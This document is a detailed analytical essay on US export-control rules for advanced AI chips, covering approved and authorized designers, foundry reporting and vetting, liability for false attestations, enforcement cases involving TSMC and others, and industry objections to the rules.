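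In the same rule, BIS estimated that there would be 20 more approved designers, but this is weak evidence of how many it expects to approve. It estimated 385 hours of paperwork for those 20 designers, the same figure it gave in January 2025 for 1,704 submissions of various kinds, so at least one of the estimates looks copied. BIS also said it needed more time to process applications. No company appears to have joined either list by applying so far, which makes it hard to know how long a review takes or how strict it is.

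### The End-User Review Committee

The End-User Review Committee decides every request to join a list, leave it or change an entry. The committee consists of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and from other agencies where appropriate. It also decides which companies go on the Entity List.

Section 748.16 contains an open-ended set of factors that the committee may consider:

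- whether the applicant has engaged only in appropriate end uses
- its record of compliance with US export controls
- whether officials should visit it before approval
- whether it can meet the obligations of an approved company
- whether it can guard against misuse and diversion of computing resources
- its relationships with US and foreign companies

The committee also considers the applicant's home country, including its export controls and its support for international control arrangements. This would probably help a Dutch designer and hurt one from a country with few export controls.

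BIS does not say how much weight each factor carries or whether any of them is decisive. Some factors fit certain applicants better than others. Guarding against misuse of computing resources is a clear concern for Amazon or Microsoft, which rent out computing power, but a company that tests phone chips has few such resources. No factor specifically covers how accurately the applicant has described its chips in the past, although the committee could consider this as part of the applicant's compliance record.

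The Bureau of Industry and Security directs the committee to follow the procedure in supplement no. 9 to part 748 for the Validated End-User program, an older scheme for trusted foreign buyers. Adding a company takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can hold up an approval. Removing one takes only a majority. Any member may propose adding, changing or removing an entry without waiting for a request.

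### Changes, removal and refusal

A company must promptly report any material change in the information in its application to the committee, both during review and after approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats that information as a "continuing representation", meaning that the company is considered to be still making it for as long as it holds approved status.

A company must also formally request a modification if its name changes or someone else takes control of it. The committee usually approves corrections of clerical errors, but it reviews a change of ownership under all the factors for a new application. For example, if a Chinese investor bought an approved packager and became its ultimate parent, the packager would no longer meet the basic condition for being on the list. A company must request removal if it ceases to exist or can no longer comply with the rules for approved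 companies.

The government can revise, suspend or revoke an approval, in whole or in part. Section 748.16 does not specify grounds for doing so, a notice period or an appeal. Partial revocation could presumably limit an approval to certain chips or subsidiaries, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has given no example. BIS said it monitors licensing and trade data and may take milder steps, such as requiring reports from an approved company that raises security concerns.

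A company may leave voluntarily, and the committee will generally agree after considering the company's reasons and compliance record, presumably to stop companies from leaving to avoid scrutiny. The company's duties continue until BIS has amended the regulation. In another drafting error, Section 748.16 requires departing companies to keep filing the reports described in its paragraph (c), but that paragraph applies to authorized designers, and approved companies have no reports to file under it.

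A refusal does not create a new license requirement or make the company ineligible for licenses, and the company may apply again. BIS included these assurances so that companies would not be afraid to apply. But the assurances cover only the refusal itself. If an application revealed ties to a restricted company, nothing in section 748.16 would stop BIS from acting on that information.

### The Validated End-User program

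BIS set up the Validated End-User program in 2007 to ease trade with trusted companies in China. Once the committee has validated a foreign buyer, exporters can send it certain goods without applying for a license each time. The application process for the approved lists is much the same. Applicants to both schemes submit an advisory opinion request, give similar information about their business and agree to on-site reviews, and the same committee decides whether to approve them.

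A validated end user, however, is trusted to keep its promise to use the goods it receives properly, while an approved designer or packager is trusted to describe a chip correctly, often before the chip exists in its final form. On-site reviews are better suited to checking how goods are used, because an inspector can visit a validated factory and confirm that a machine is still there and doing what the company said it would. To check a datasheet, the inspector would have to test the chip or study its design. The consent form for approved companies mentions neither, referring only to reviews "to verify compliance with the EAR".

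Approval is also broader than validated end-user status. BIS validates an end user for particular goods at particular sites, so a company may have the status at one factory and not at another. The approved lists contain no such limits. An applicant has to describe the chips it expects to work on, but once the applicant is listed, a foundry can rely on its statements about other chips too. This saves the committee from reviewing every new product, but it also means the government may not have seen any information about a chip when the designer vouches for it.

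The validated end user scheme is open to Chinese companies, but the approved lists exclude any company headquartered in China, however good its record. SMIC, China's largest foundry, was among the first validated end users in 2007. It has been on the Entity List since December 2020.

In December 2024, BIS also took validated status away from some companies in the same rule that added others to the Entity List.

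## Authorized designers: a temporary status with reporting duties

A foundry or packager can also use performance figures from a designer that is not on the approved list if that designer is an "authorized designer". For now, a designer that meets the conditions has this status automatically. After 31 December 2026, it will also need to have applied for approval, and the status will last only 180 days from the application. BIS had planned this change for 13 April 2026 but postponed it a few days beforehand.

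Authorized status matters most in countries with few or no approved designers. South Korea has none, so a foundry can accept performance figures from Korean AI chip start-ups such as FuriosaAI and Rebellions only if the start-ups are authorized.

### Who qualifies

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security set three conditions in Note 1 to 3A090.a:

- The designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5.
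- The designer is not located in Macau or a D:5 country, and its ultimate parent does not have its headquarters there.
- The designer has agreed to give its foundry certain information, which the foundry must report to BIS.

The British AI chip designer Graphcore, owned by Japan's SoftBank, passes the first two tests. A designer headquartered in Singapore or Israel fails the first because neither country is in A:1 or A:5.

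BIS argued that companies in the eligible places are generally less likely to give a foundry false specifications, because these places belong to international export control arrangements, have the power to control sensitive goods, or have other reasons to ensure compliance. BIS based this judgment on the places as a whole, and the US government does not vet each designer before a foundry relies on that designer's figures.

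The binding text uses "located in" without defining it, so its meaning is unclear for a company with offices in several countries. A German designer with an engineering office in Shanghai is arguably located in both Germany and China. In one passage of its explanation, BIS instead wrote "headquartered", a narrower term that would let the German company qualify.

The ownership test applies only to the ultimate parent, so a Chinese investor with a minority stake does not disqualify a designer. An ultimate parent in a D:1 or D:4 country, such as the United Arab Emirates, does not disqualify a designer either, unless that country is also in D:5.

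There is no list of authorized designers, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff points out. Each foundry has to decide whether its customer qualifies, and outsiders cannot tell how many designers have the status.

### The foundry's quarterly report

The designer supplies information, but the foundry files the report. BIS chose this arrangement because only a few foundries can make 3A090.a chips, while many more companies design them. Under section 743.9 of the EAR, the foundry emails BIS a report every quarter with:

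- the designer's name, address and contact person
- the foundry's own name and address at the top of each page
- a completed customer vetting form
- a description of each category of chip it sold to the designer that quarter, including who designed it, the product name, the model number if known, and the quantity

The foundry's report does not have to include the chip's TPP, performance density or transistor count, or the datasheet the foundry relied on. BIS could learn from the report alone that a designer bought 200,000 units of a named chip, but not what the designer told the foundry about the chip's performance.

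It is also unclear which chips a foundry must report. Section 743.9 covers chips that are "specified under ECCN 3A090.a or presumed to be" (an ECCN is an entry's number in the control list). A foundry could argue that a datasheet from an authorized designer overcomes the presumption, so the chip is no longer presumed to be a 3A090.a chip. On that reading, the foundry would report only chips that the designer says are above the limit. BIS would get no reports on chips the designer says are below it, where a false datasheet would do the most damage.

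The broader reading, under which the foundry also reports chips it has cleared, fits the rule's purpose better because BIS said it wanted to see how foundries and authorized designers verify chips. But the drafting leaves this unclear, since some items in section 743.9 mention presumed chips and others mention only chips "classified under" 3A090.a.

The deadlines in the regulation also differ from those in the explanation that the Bureau of Industry and Security published with it:

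| Shipments made from | Deadline in the regulation (30 days after the period ends) | Deadline in BIS's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February to 30 April | 30 May | 31 May |
| 1 May to 31 July | 30 August | 31 August |
| 1 August to 31 October | 30 November | 30 November |
| 1 November to 31 January | 2 March (1 March in a leap year) | 28 February |

A cautious foundry would file each report by the earlier date. The regulation and the explanation give the same deadline only for the first report, which was due on 31 May 2025. However, the regulation starts that report's period on 15 January 2025, the day before the rule took effect, while the explanation starts it on 31 January.

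Because the reports are quarterly, BIS may learn of a shipment months after it has left. A foundry that shipped chips on 1 August 2026 had until 30 November to report them. The reports can help BIS notice a suspicious customer and stop later orders, but they come too late to block the first one.

Once a designer becomes approved, the foundry can leave shipments to it out of the reports.

### The customer vetting form

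The form in supplement no. 2 to part 743 has 21 yes-or-no questions. BIS worded them so that "yes" is always the worrying answer. Several refer to the Consolidated Screening List, a US government database that combines the Entity List with other lists of restricted parties.

| Question | What a "yes" means |
|---|---|
| 1.A | The designer has no website. |
| 1.B | The website's IP address is in a different region from the designer's physical address. |
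| 1.C | The phone number has a different country code from the physical address. |
| 1.D | The email address does not use the company's domain name. |
| 1.E | The physical address is invalid. |
| 1.F | The designer claims to be civilian but shares an address with a military facility. |
| 1.G | Public company records contradict what the designer says about its business, such as its size. |
| 2.A | The designer's name matches an entry on the screening list. |
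| 2.B | Its address matches an entry on the list. |
| 2.C | Its senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a listed party. |
| 3.A | A parent, subsidiary or ultimate beneficial owner has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. |
| 3.B | A company in the same corporate group matches a name or address on the screening list. |
| 3.C | Another party to the transaction is located or has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. |
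| 4.A | The stated end use does not fit the designer's business. |
| 4.B | The quantity does not fit the designer's size. |
| 4.C | The final destination is a freight forwarder, a company that arranges shipping for others. |
| 4.D | The transaction involves several freight forwarders in third countries. |
| 4.E | The designer has refused to answer questions about end users and end uses. |
| 4.F | Invoices or other supporting documents name parties other than the designer. |
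| 4.G | The designer is paying more than the known market price. |
| 4.H | Payments come from third-country entities with no other role in the transaction. |

A "yes" does not disqualify the designer. The form has a column for explaining how the concern was resolved, and many honest companies will need it. For example, a Dutch designer with a sales subsidiary in Shanghai has to answer "yes" to question 3.A, and companies that simply host their websites abroad will have to answer "yes" to question 1.B.

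The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats an unresolved "yes" on the form as a red flag, so the foundry must resolve the doubt or raise it with BIS before going ahead with the transaction. BIS may not see the form itself until months after this vetting. The foundry must also include the form in every quarterly report and keep a copy.

BIS left some doubt about who should fill in the form. WSGR describes it as part of the information the designer submits and the foundry passes on, which matches the definition of an authorized designer. But the questions refer to the designer as "the entity", and question 4.E makes little sense if the designer is answering for itself. The safest approach is for the designer to supply the facts and the foundry to check them and write the answers.

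A front company could easily pass some of the questions. For very little money, it can buy a domain name, set up a matching email address and rent an office with a local phone number. Hiding its owners or the background of its lead engineers is harder, so a foundry probably learns more from questions 2.C and 3.A, if it checks the answers against independent records. None of the questions covers the chip's design or performance, so the foundry still relies on the designer's figures and its own technical checks for those.

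### The deadline moves from April to December 2026

Under the January 2025 rule, every designer that met the three conditions would have been authorized until 13 April 2026. After that date, a designer would also have needed to apply for approval.

In a final rule effective 7 April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) postponed the change from 13 April to 31 December 2026 by replacing the date wherever it appeared in Note 1. The rule did not alter the three conditions or the 180-day limit. BIS said the extension would give companies more time to apply and give the agency more time to process applications. Law firm guides from early 2025, including those by ArentFox Schiff and WSGR, still give the April date.

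BIS did not say in the April rule how many designers had applied, or whether any had.

The November 2026 amendment does not appear to have changed the definition or the new date. Neither is in BIS's summary, and Morrison Foerster says the narrowed routes affect designers that are not "approved" or "authorized". An authorized designer's figures therefore still overcome the presumption.

### How long an application protects a designer

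The 180 days start when the designer submits its application, and Note 1 does not extend them if BIS takes longer to decide. Under the original schedule, a designer that applied on 13 April 2026 would have lost its authorized status around 10 October, even if BIS had not yet decided.

The April extension produced an odd result for designers that applied early. Until the end of 2026, they are authorized with or without an application. From then on, they need an application that is no more than 180 days old, and BIS did not restart the clock for those already submitted. Read literally, Note 1 gives these results for designers still waiting for an answer:

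| Application submitted | 180 days end | Status from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2026 | 10 October 2026 | Not authorized |
| 4 July 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Not authorized |
| 1 October 2026 | 30 March 2027 | Authorized until 30 March |
| 31 December 2026 | 29 June 2027 | Authorized until 29 June |
| 1 March 2027 | 28 August 2027 | Authorized only from 1 March to 28 August |

A designer that applied in April would therefore lose its status almost six months before one that waited until the last day. BIS is unlikely to have wanted this, since it extended the deadline partly because it needed more time itself.

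The introduction to the April rule suggests a different arrangement. BIS wrote there that it must receive applications by 31 December, "after which time, applicants may be considered authorized IC designers for 180 days". This could mean that everyone who applies in time is authorized until late June 2027, and that a designer applying in March 2027 gets no temporary status. But BIS changed only the date in Note 1, which sets no final deadline for applications and counts the 180 days from each designer's submission. Early applicants would be unwise to rely on the introduction without written confirmation from BIS.

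Note 1 also leaves a one-day gap. One test applies "prior to" 31 December and another applies "after" it, so neither covers the day itself.

### If BIS has not answered in time

A designer can continue production after its 180 days run out, but it can no longer use its own performance figures to clear a chip, so its foundry has to find another way to ship the chip.

The simplest option is a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packager, which would work for many phone chips but not for the largest processors.

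Since November 2026, the transistor count has been unavailable for some designers that qualify for authorized status. According to 이, BIS closed both transistor-count routes if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five countries added that month. A designer in Taiwan with a Singaporean parent can be authorized, because the parent is outside Macau and D:5. Once that status expires, the designer's foundry cannot use a count and can overcome the presumption only if BIS approves the designer.

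If no route is open, the foundry has to treat the chip as a 3A090.a chip. It cannot use the ACM license exception, which requires an approved or authorized designer for such chips. Whether it needs a license depends on the chip's destination and recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the worldwide license requirement in November 2026. Sending dies from Taiwan to a South Korean packager in South Korea should therefore no longer require a license, but sending them to a Malaysian packager in Malaysia would.

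The designer could also apply again, but Note 1 does not address whether a second application starts another 180 days. In ArentFox Schiff's summary, the designer must have applied "within the past 180 days", which would allow it to renew its status by reapplying. The regulation, however, ends the status 180 days after "the submission of its application", and BIS could reasonably object to repeated applications that extend a temporary status indefinitely.

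## The case for relying on vetted companies

Approved and authorized designers can vouch for chips that no US official has examined. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defends this arrangement mainly on the practical grounds that companies in the supply chain already have the information the controls depend on, and the government would struggle to collect it. The idea also has some support in Congress. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, a House member wants the government to enforce the rule so that chipmakers "conduct adequate due diligence on their customers".

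### Why BIS turned to foundries and packagers

The Bureau of Industry and Security presents the rule partly as a response to companies that had commented on the chip controls since 2022. They had often asked for more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip was below the limits. Without it, a foundry risked a violation if it believed the wrong customer and lost business if it turned away every doubtful order. The rule removes much of that uncertainty by specifying whose statements about a chip a foundry can accept.

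A foundry would need to do a lot of engineering work to calculate a chip's multiplications per second from its layout, which contains billions of transistors and the wires between them. BIS therefore relies on the node and the transistor count, which companies in the supply chain can check with little effort, and on trusted designers' figures for processors too large to pass by count. Contracts also keep the foundry out of the design file, but BIS could have required foundries to insist on access, and one as large as TSMC would probably get it.

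The argument also depends on the number of different chips. TSMC alone made more than 11,000 different products for over 500 customers in 2024, counting both old and new nodes. BIS would need a large staff of chip engineers to examine just the advanced ones before they shipped. Instead, it leaves the reporting to a few foundries, which it considers best placed to provide information about possible diversion. Governments similarly use banks to detect money laundering, and BIS borrowed the banking term "Know Your Customer" for its vetting form.

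The rule should also make evasion harder. A front company used to need only a plausible story for one foundry, but now its order also has to overcome the presumption. Before the rule was in use, BIS predicted that companies headquartered in China would find it "much more difficult" to get AI chips through such fronts. It has published no results since.

### Who does what

The table compares the duties before and after the January 2025 rule. It leaves out the changes of November 2026.

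| Duty | When | BIS | Foundry | Packager | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the chip | Before | Sets the limits and answers questions | Classifies what it ships, often from the customer's figures | Same as the foundry | Supplies figures |
| | After | Also sets the presumption and decides whose evidence counts | Presumes 3A090.a unless it has accepted evidence | Same as the foundry | Supplies figures, which count only if it is approved or authorized |
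| Checking the customer | Before | Publishes the Entity List and red flags | Screens customers and resolves red flags | Same as the foundry | Answers questions |
| | After | Also vets companies for the two lists | Also handles a vetting form for each authorized designer | No new duty | Supplies information for the form if authorized |
| Counting transistors | Before | Sets a red flag at 50 billion with HBM | Looks out for chips above that number | Same as the foundry | No set duty |
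| | After | Sets the counting method and lower limits | Counts if it packages the die itself and uses that route | Counts if it is approved and the foundry uses that route | No set duty |
| Reporting | Before | Gets no regular reports on designers | None | None | None |
| | After | Gets quarterly reports | Reports on authorized designers | None, unless BIS asks | Gives the foundry information if authorized |
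| Keeping records | Before | Can demand export records | Keeps records of its exports | Same as the foundry | Keeps records of its own exports |
| | After | Can also demand the new records | Also keeps the vetting forms | Also keeps its application if it applies for approval | Also keeps its application if it applies for approval |

The foundry does most of the new routine work. BIS now vets companies, but it still doesn't examine individual chips unless someone applies for a license or asks for advice.

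The Bureau of Industry and Security added the vetting forms and the applications for approval to its list of required records, but not the datasheets and transistor attestations. Investigators would need those to find out who had lied, but the general duty to keep documents about an export should cover them too.

### Who is liable for a false attestation

The EAR prohibit companies from making false or misleading statements in connection with an export, whether to BIS directly or through someone else. A designer that understates a chip's performance to its foundry, or a packager that gives a false transistor count, therefore breaks the rules even if it never contacts the US government.

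The foundry can be liable as well, even if it was deceived. Under Note 1, an accepted attestation "will overcome the presumption", but the note does not guarantee the foundry protection if the attestation turns out to be false. A chip above the limits is a 3A090.a chip regardless of what is on its datasheet, and shipping it without a required license is a violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the exporter knew about the violation. A federal appeals court upheld this approach under an earlier export law in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993).

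TSMC warns investors in its annual report for 2025 that export controls often depend on characteristics that foundries "may not be able to verify independently", and that the company could be found in violation because of a customer's product. TSMC has an obvious interest in making this point, but BIS describes the problem the same way.

A foundry's knowledge still matters. Under BIS's rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely, and BIS can infer it if a company consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning more. For the foreign direct product rule, the relevant knowledge is about where a chip is going, so a foundry can't escape US jurisdiction by showing that it misjudged the chip's performance. Knowledge matters more under other provisions, such as the ban on going ahead with a transaction when a company knows that a violation has occurred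 or is about to occur.

Suppose an approved designer sends a datasheet with a TPP of 500 for a package that holds a very large die and six stacks of HBM. A chip that slow would hardly need so much fast memory, and the foundry's engineers would see the mismatch. If the foundry shipped the chip without asking about it, BIS could argue that the foundry had consciously disregarded the facts. The designer's approved status would not by itself protect the foundry, because, as WilmerHale points out, the new checks supplement the foundry's existing duties.

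A foundry with a credible datasheet from an approved designer and no warning signs would be in a much better position. Under its penalty guidelines, BIS considers whether a company acted willfully, how good its compliance program was and whether it cooperated. No public case seems to have tested how much protection an attestation under Note 1 gives.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the penalties:

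- **Civil fines** can reach $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.
- **Criminal penalties** apply to willful violations. They go up to $1 million per violation, and individuals can also get up to 20 years in prison.
- **Denial of export privileges** bars a company from trade in items subject to the EAR. For a chip company that depends on American software and machines, this could be far worse than a fine.

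None of this deters a shell company with no assets or future business to protect, so BIS has good reason to want the attestation from an established company.

### The investigation of TSMC

TSMC is an approved packager, and US officials have been investigating whether it broke the export rules. In October 2024, TSMC told US and Taiwanese authorities that a chip it had made for a customer might have ended up with a restricted company or in one of that company's products. The following month, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping China any chips at 7 nanometers or more advanced that could be used for AI, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). BIS still put TSMC on the packager list two months later.

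In April 2025, two unnamed people told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle an investigation into its work for Sophgo, the designer whose order matched the die in Huawei's processor. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) noted that it was unclear how and when the case would end. If the figure reflects the maximum penalty of twice the transaction value, the chips were worth at least $500 million.

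The Commerce Department usually starts such a case with a proposed charging letter, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. The letter lists the alleged violations, the value of the transactions and how the fine was calculated, and the company has 30 days to respond. When the article was published, the department had taken no official action against TSMC.

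No charge or settlement in the case appears to have become public by early December 2026. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC says it has been cooperating with requests for information and documents, and mentions no penalty. It lists a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding.

A large fine would give other foundries a strong reason to question even a plausible customer, because they would see that being deceived is a weak defense. If the case ends without a penalty, they will have less reason to spend money on checks beyond the minimum.

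### Do listed companies have more to lose than to gain?

The whole design assumes that a listed company would lose more from a false statement than it could gain. Fines alone do not guarantee this. If the company earns a given profit on an illegal sale, lying pays whenever the chance of being caught is below this level:

break-even chance of being caught = profit from the sale ÷ fine

If a company earns 50 cents on each dollar of sales and the fine is twice the sale's value, it breaks even when its chance of being caught is 0.5 ÷ 2, or 25 percent. Actual fines can be much lower than the maximum. According to Claims Journal, Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for shipping hard disk drives worth over $1.1 billion to Huawei, or about 27 cents per dollar of sales. At that rate, a company with a 50 percent margin would profit even if it were certain to be caught.

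BIS has been tougher since. In February 2026, Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay over $252 million for 56 unlawful shipments to the Chinese foundry SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) puts the value of the goods at about $126 million, so the penalty was the legal maximum of twice that value. The company also had to agree to two internal audits of its export compliance program.

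These cases are evidence that a valuable reputation is not enough to keep a company within the rules. Both companies were large and established, with a lot of lawful business to protect. But neither case involved a false datasheet. A company may ship to a restricted customer because it read the law aggressively, whereas a false performance figure is harder to excuse.

The assumption seems most convincing for packagers. A packager's fee is usually a small part of the chip's price, so it has little to gain by helping a customer hide what the chip can do. An approved designer has more to gain because it collects the full price. However, if it sells the chip openly, buyers and reviewers will soon measure the chip's real performance, a public test that a custom chip for a single customer doesn't get.

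Removal from the list may also be a weaker penalty than it seems. Until the end of 2026, a Taiwanese designer that BIS removed could apparently still qualify as an authorized designer, because Note 1 does not exclude companies that have lost approval. TSMC would lose even less, since it could still give transistor counts for dies it packages itself. BIS could instead threaten to deny TSMC export privileges, but a fine is a much more believable threat, because denying those privileges would cut off the main supplier of America's own AI chips.

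TSMC seems wary of taking risks. It reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers in November 2026 after BIS tightened the presumption (Morales 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). This fits the view that a doubtful order is not worth the risk to a company with so much else to lose. The pause is weaker evidence of honesty, since TSMC was responding to a change in the law. No listed company is publicly known to have given a false attestation, but BIS has not said how many attestations it has checked.

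### What the government still has to do

Even when companies' attestations are truthful, the government still has to decide whom to trust, keep the lists up to date, and act on the reports it receives, sometimes faster than the quarterly schedule allows. In the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) spelled out its power to notify a company directly that a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR and needs a license. Officials can give this notice by phone or in person but must confirm it in writing within two working days. BIS could use such a notice to stop a suspicious order before the chips leave the factory.

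The government also has to find out where chips go after they are sold. The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) described one such case in a joint statement about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for possible export violations. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

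Nvidia is an approved designer, and the statement contains no suggestion that it misdescribed its chips. An accurate datasheet would not have helped, because the investigators wanted to know who ended up with the chips. Nvidia could supply sales records, but government agents had to make an official site visit, and only prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

The two departments say they have charged 17 people in six investigations into chip smuggling under the Trump administration. They also say monetary penalties across all export control cases have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. They don't give the totals or the periods behind that figure, and a single settlement the size of Applied Materials' could account for much of the increase.

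## Industry's objections to the lists

BIS issued the January 2025 rule without proposing it first but accepted comments until 14 March. Two days later, the rule's docket, BIS-2024-0055, held 15 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). One came from the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), a trade group whose members make up more than 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of the industry elsewhere.

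The association wanted exemptions for chips it considers harmless, and clearer rules on who can vouch for a chip and how. It also asked BIS to quickly publish answers to frequently asked questions, so that companies would not have to guess. It did not ask BIS to withdraw the presumption or the lists.

BIS does not appear to have granted any of these requests or replied to them. Its April 2026 rule changed one date and did not mention the comments. Its summary of the November 2026 amendment describes tighter treatment of some designers but no new exemptions. US agencies normally have to respond to significant comments on a rule, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from that procedure. The lack of a reply is therefore poor evidence that BIS found the arguments weak.

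### Chips far below the limits

The presumption applies to advanced logic chips of any size, so the association asked BIS to exempt those with fewer than 10 billion transistors. It argued that these smaller chips are unlikely to be used to train AI models, which it understood to be the main concern behind the controls.

Large designers would gain little from this exemption, because they can already clear a small chip with a datasheet. It would have mattered more to a company that cannot be an authorized designer, such as an Israeli designer of chips for car cameras. Under the January 2025 rule, that company's foundry had to package the chip itself or use an approved packager, even if the chip had only 2 billion transistors. With the exemption, the foundry could have used any packager without needing an attestation.

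The association did not explain how it chose 10 billion, and a chip with fewer transistors can still reach the legal limits. On a process that fits 100 million transistors into each square millimeter, 10 billion transistors take up 100 square millimeters. A die of that size reaches the 3A090.a limits if its TPP is 1,600, which is a performance density of 16. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, has a density of about 19. A die just under 100 square millimeters with the same density would have a TPP of about 1,900, so it would be controlled but not covered by the presumption. It would still need a license wherever 3A090.a chips do, but the foundry would again be relying on its customer to disclose that the chip is controlled.

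The association offered a narrower version in case BIS was worried about small chips with HBM. It would exclude chips with HBM or an equivalent, such as a fast connection between dies. This version would be much safer because the hypothetical die has about an eighth of the H100's performance and, without fast memory or fast links to other dies, would be poorly suited to building a large AI system.

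### Prototypes and test chips

A designer that wants to try out a new chip often can't afford a full production run. Foundries therefore offer multi-project wafers, which carry designs from several customers who share the cost. Each run is called a shuttle, and a customer typically gets a few hundred copies of its design.

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that Note 1 imposes a substantial burden on every such order. Foundries usually ship these prototypes as bare dies or wafers, while the transistor-count routes depend on the final package. The association proposed three possible solutions:

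- BIS could exempt multi-project wafers altogether.
- It could accept a foundry's statement that the chip itself has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- It could drop the approved-packager requirements for up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer on each shuttle.

One of the association's arguments is weak. It said that each die's transistor count is fixed once the foundry has cut the wafer, which reduces the risk that someone will package the dies into a more powerful chip. But this is true of any finished die, and a packager can still join several together, which is why BIS chose to count transistors over the whole package.

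The small volume is a better argument. If all 600 AI accelerator dies in the earlier example worked, each with a TPP of 3,000, their combined TPP would be 1.8 million. According to Morrison Foerster, in November 2026 BIS set a threshold of 12 million for the computing power that a data center can provide to companies headquartered in Macau or D:5 countries before it needs a license. One shuttle would supply 15 percent of that amount.

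The proposed cap applies to each shuttle, so a customer could exceed 12 million TPP by booking seven shuttles. The alternative cap of 10 wafers is looser still, because 10 wafers could hold more than 2,000 dies of 250 square millimeters each. An annual limit for each customer and its affiliates would keep most of the benefit for start-ups and make the exemption harder to abuse.

The association also asked for an exemption for the test chips that foundries make to check their own manufacturing processes. A foundry may send these chips to an outside packager and then take them back. The presumption exists because customers may lie to foundries, but a foundry has no customer for its test chips. None of the routes fits these chips well either. To use its own performance figures, a foundry that is not an approved designer would have to qualify as an authorized one, which requires an agreement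 to supply information to the foundry, in this case itself.

This request seems easy to grant, although the proposed wording needs work. The association's explanation refers to test chips sent to an approved packager, but the sentence it drafted for Note 1 would cover any packager. A foundry could then send advanced dies to an unvetted company on the sole condition that the company return them.

### Counting transistors before packaging

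The association also objected that an approved packager must attest to a transistor count before it receives the dies. It said the packager cannot do this accurately at that point, partly because it lacks technical details from the foundry, and asked BIS to let foundries ship to approved packagers without the attestation.

"Impossible" is probably too strong, since the foundry can supply the missing details. But if the customer changes the order after the dies arrive, the packager will have attested to a package it never made.

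The explanation that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published with the January 2025 rule gives the association some support. One passage describes processing by an approved packager as enough to overcome the presumption, without mentioning an attestation, but the binding text requires one. BIS could meet the objection by letting the dies travel to the approved packager first and requiring the count before the finished chip leaves. An improper order would then come to light only after the foundry had made and shipped the dies.

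The association also wanted BIS to exclude dummy transistors from the count. These are non-working structures that add no computing power. Designers use them to fill gaps in the layout so that printing, etching and polishing affect the whole surface evenly.

This change would affect transistor counts taken from the layout file, but not estimates based on the die's area. If the layout shows 31 billion transistors and 2 billion are dummies, excluding the dummies would bring the chip below the 30 billion limit.

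The Bureau of Industry and Security includes "passive" transistors in the layout method without defining the term, which most naturally covers dummy transistors. The association is right that the rule never names dummy transistors, but a cautious foundry would count them.

### Subsidiaries and divided packaging work

BIS does not specify in either list whether an entry covers a company's subsidiaries. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to confirm that entries cover subsidiaries wherever they are located. It argued that the parent is responsible for its subsidiary's checks in any case, and that if American-owned plants abroad lacked approval, foreign packagers would take their business.

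The heading of this request covers only wholly owned subsidiaries of US companies, but its final paragraph covers all subsidiaries of approved packagers. The broader version would include joint ventures and partly owned companies that the parent controls. A minority partner in China might then influence a plant whose statements BIS accepts. Limiting approval to wholly owned subsidiaries would avoid this problem.

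As a fallback, the association asked BIS to accept a parent company's attestation for chips packaged at its plants in D:5 countries. Amkor's US headquarters could then vouch for a package assembled in Shanghai. A US parent is more exposed to American penalties than a local manager is, but it would rely on the plant's records. BIS has reason to be wary of this request, since it does not accept a foundry's own transistor count for packaging done in a D:5 country.

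The association also asked BIS to exclude companies that only test chips, saying that only the company doing the packaging can check the transistor count. BIS defines an OSAT as a company that assembles, packages and tests chips, but section 748.16 lets a company apply if it does any one of these things.

The wording of Note 1 supports the association here, because an approved company's count is acceptable only if that company packaged the chip. Approval is therefore of little use for pure testing work, the main business of several companies on the list, including KESM, Ardentec and Doosan Tesna. A foundry that sees one of these names on the list could easily assume that having the company test its chips is enough.

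Removing testers would not settle what happens when several companies share the packaging. One may add the metal bumps that connect a die to its base, another may join the die to its memory, and a third may seal the package. Note 1 doesn't specify which of these steps "an approved 'OSAT' company" has to perform. The company that completes the package can best count the dies inside, but it may need the earlier companies to tell it which nodes the dies came from.

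### Problems for smaller designers

The association did not ask for higher transistor limits, and it said typical commercial chips were well below the levels that concern BIS. It also did not object to the quarterly reports, the customer vetting form or the exclusion of designers outside Taiwan and allied countries from authorized status. These provisions matter little to the large American designers that were on the approved list from the start.

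The transistor limits could become a problem for unlisted designers as ordinary chips grow. Apple's M4, a 2024 processor for tablets and laptops, has 28 billion transistors, and counting by area would probably put it over 30 billion. Apple can use a datasheet instead. A designer that is neither approved nor authorized would need the layout method for a similar chip to have a chance of passing, and its next model might fail under either method. The higher limits for packages without HBM give some relief from 2027, but BIS set them in advance and has no mechanism for adjusting them to the market.

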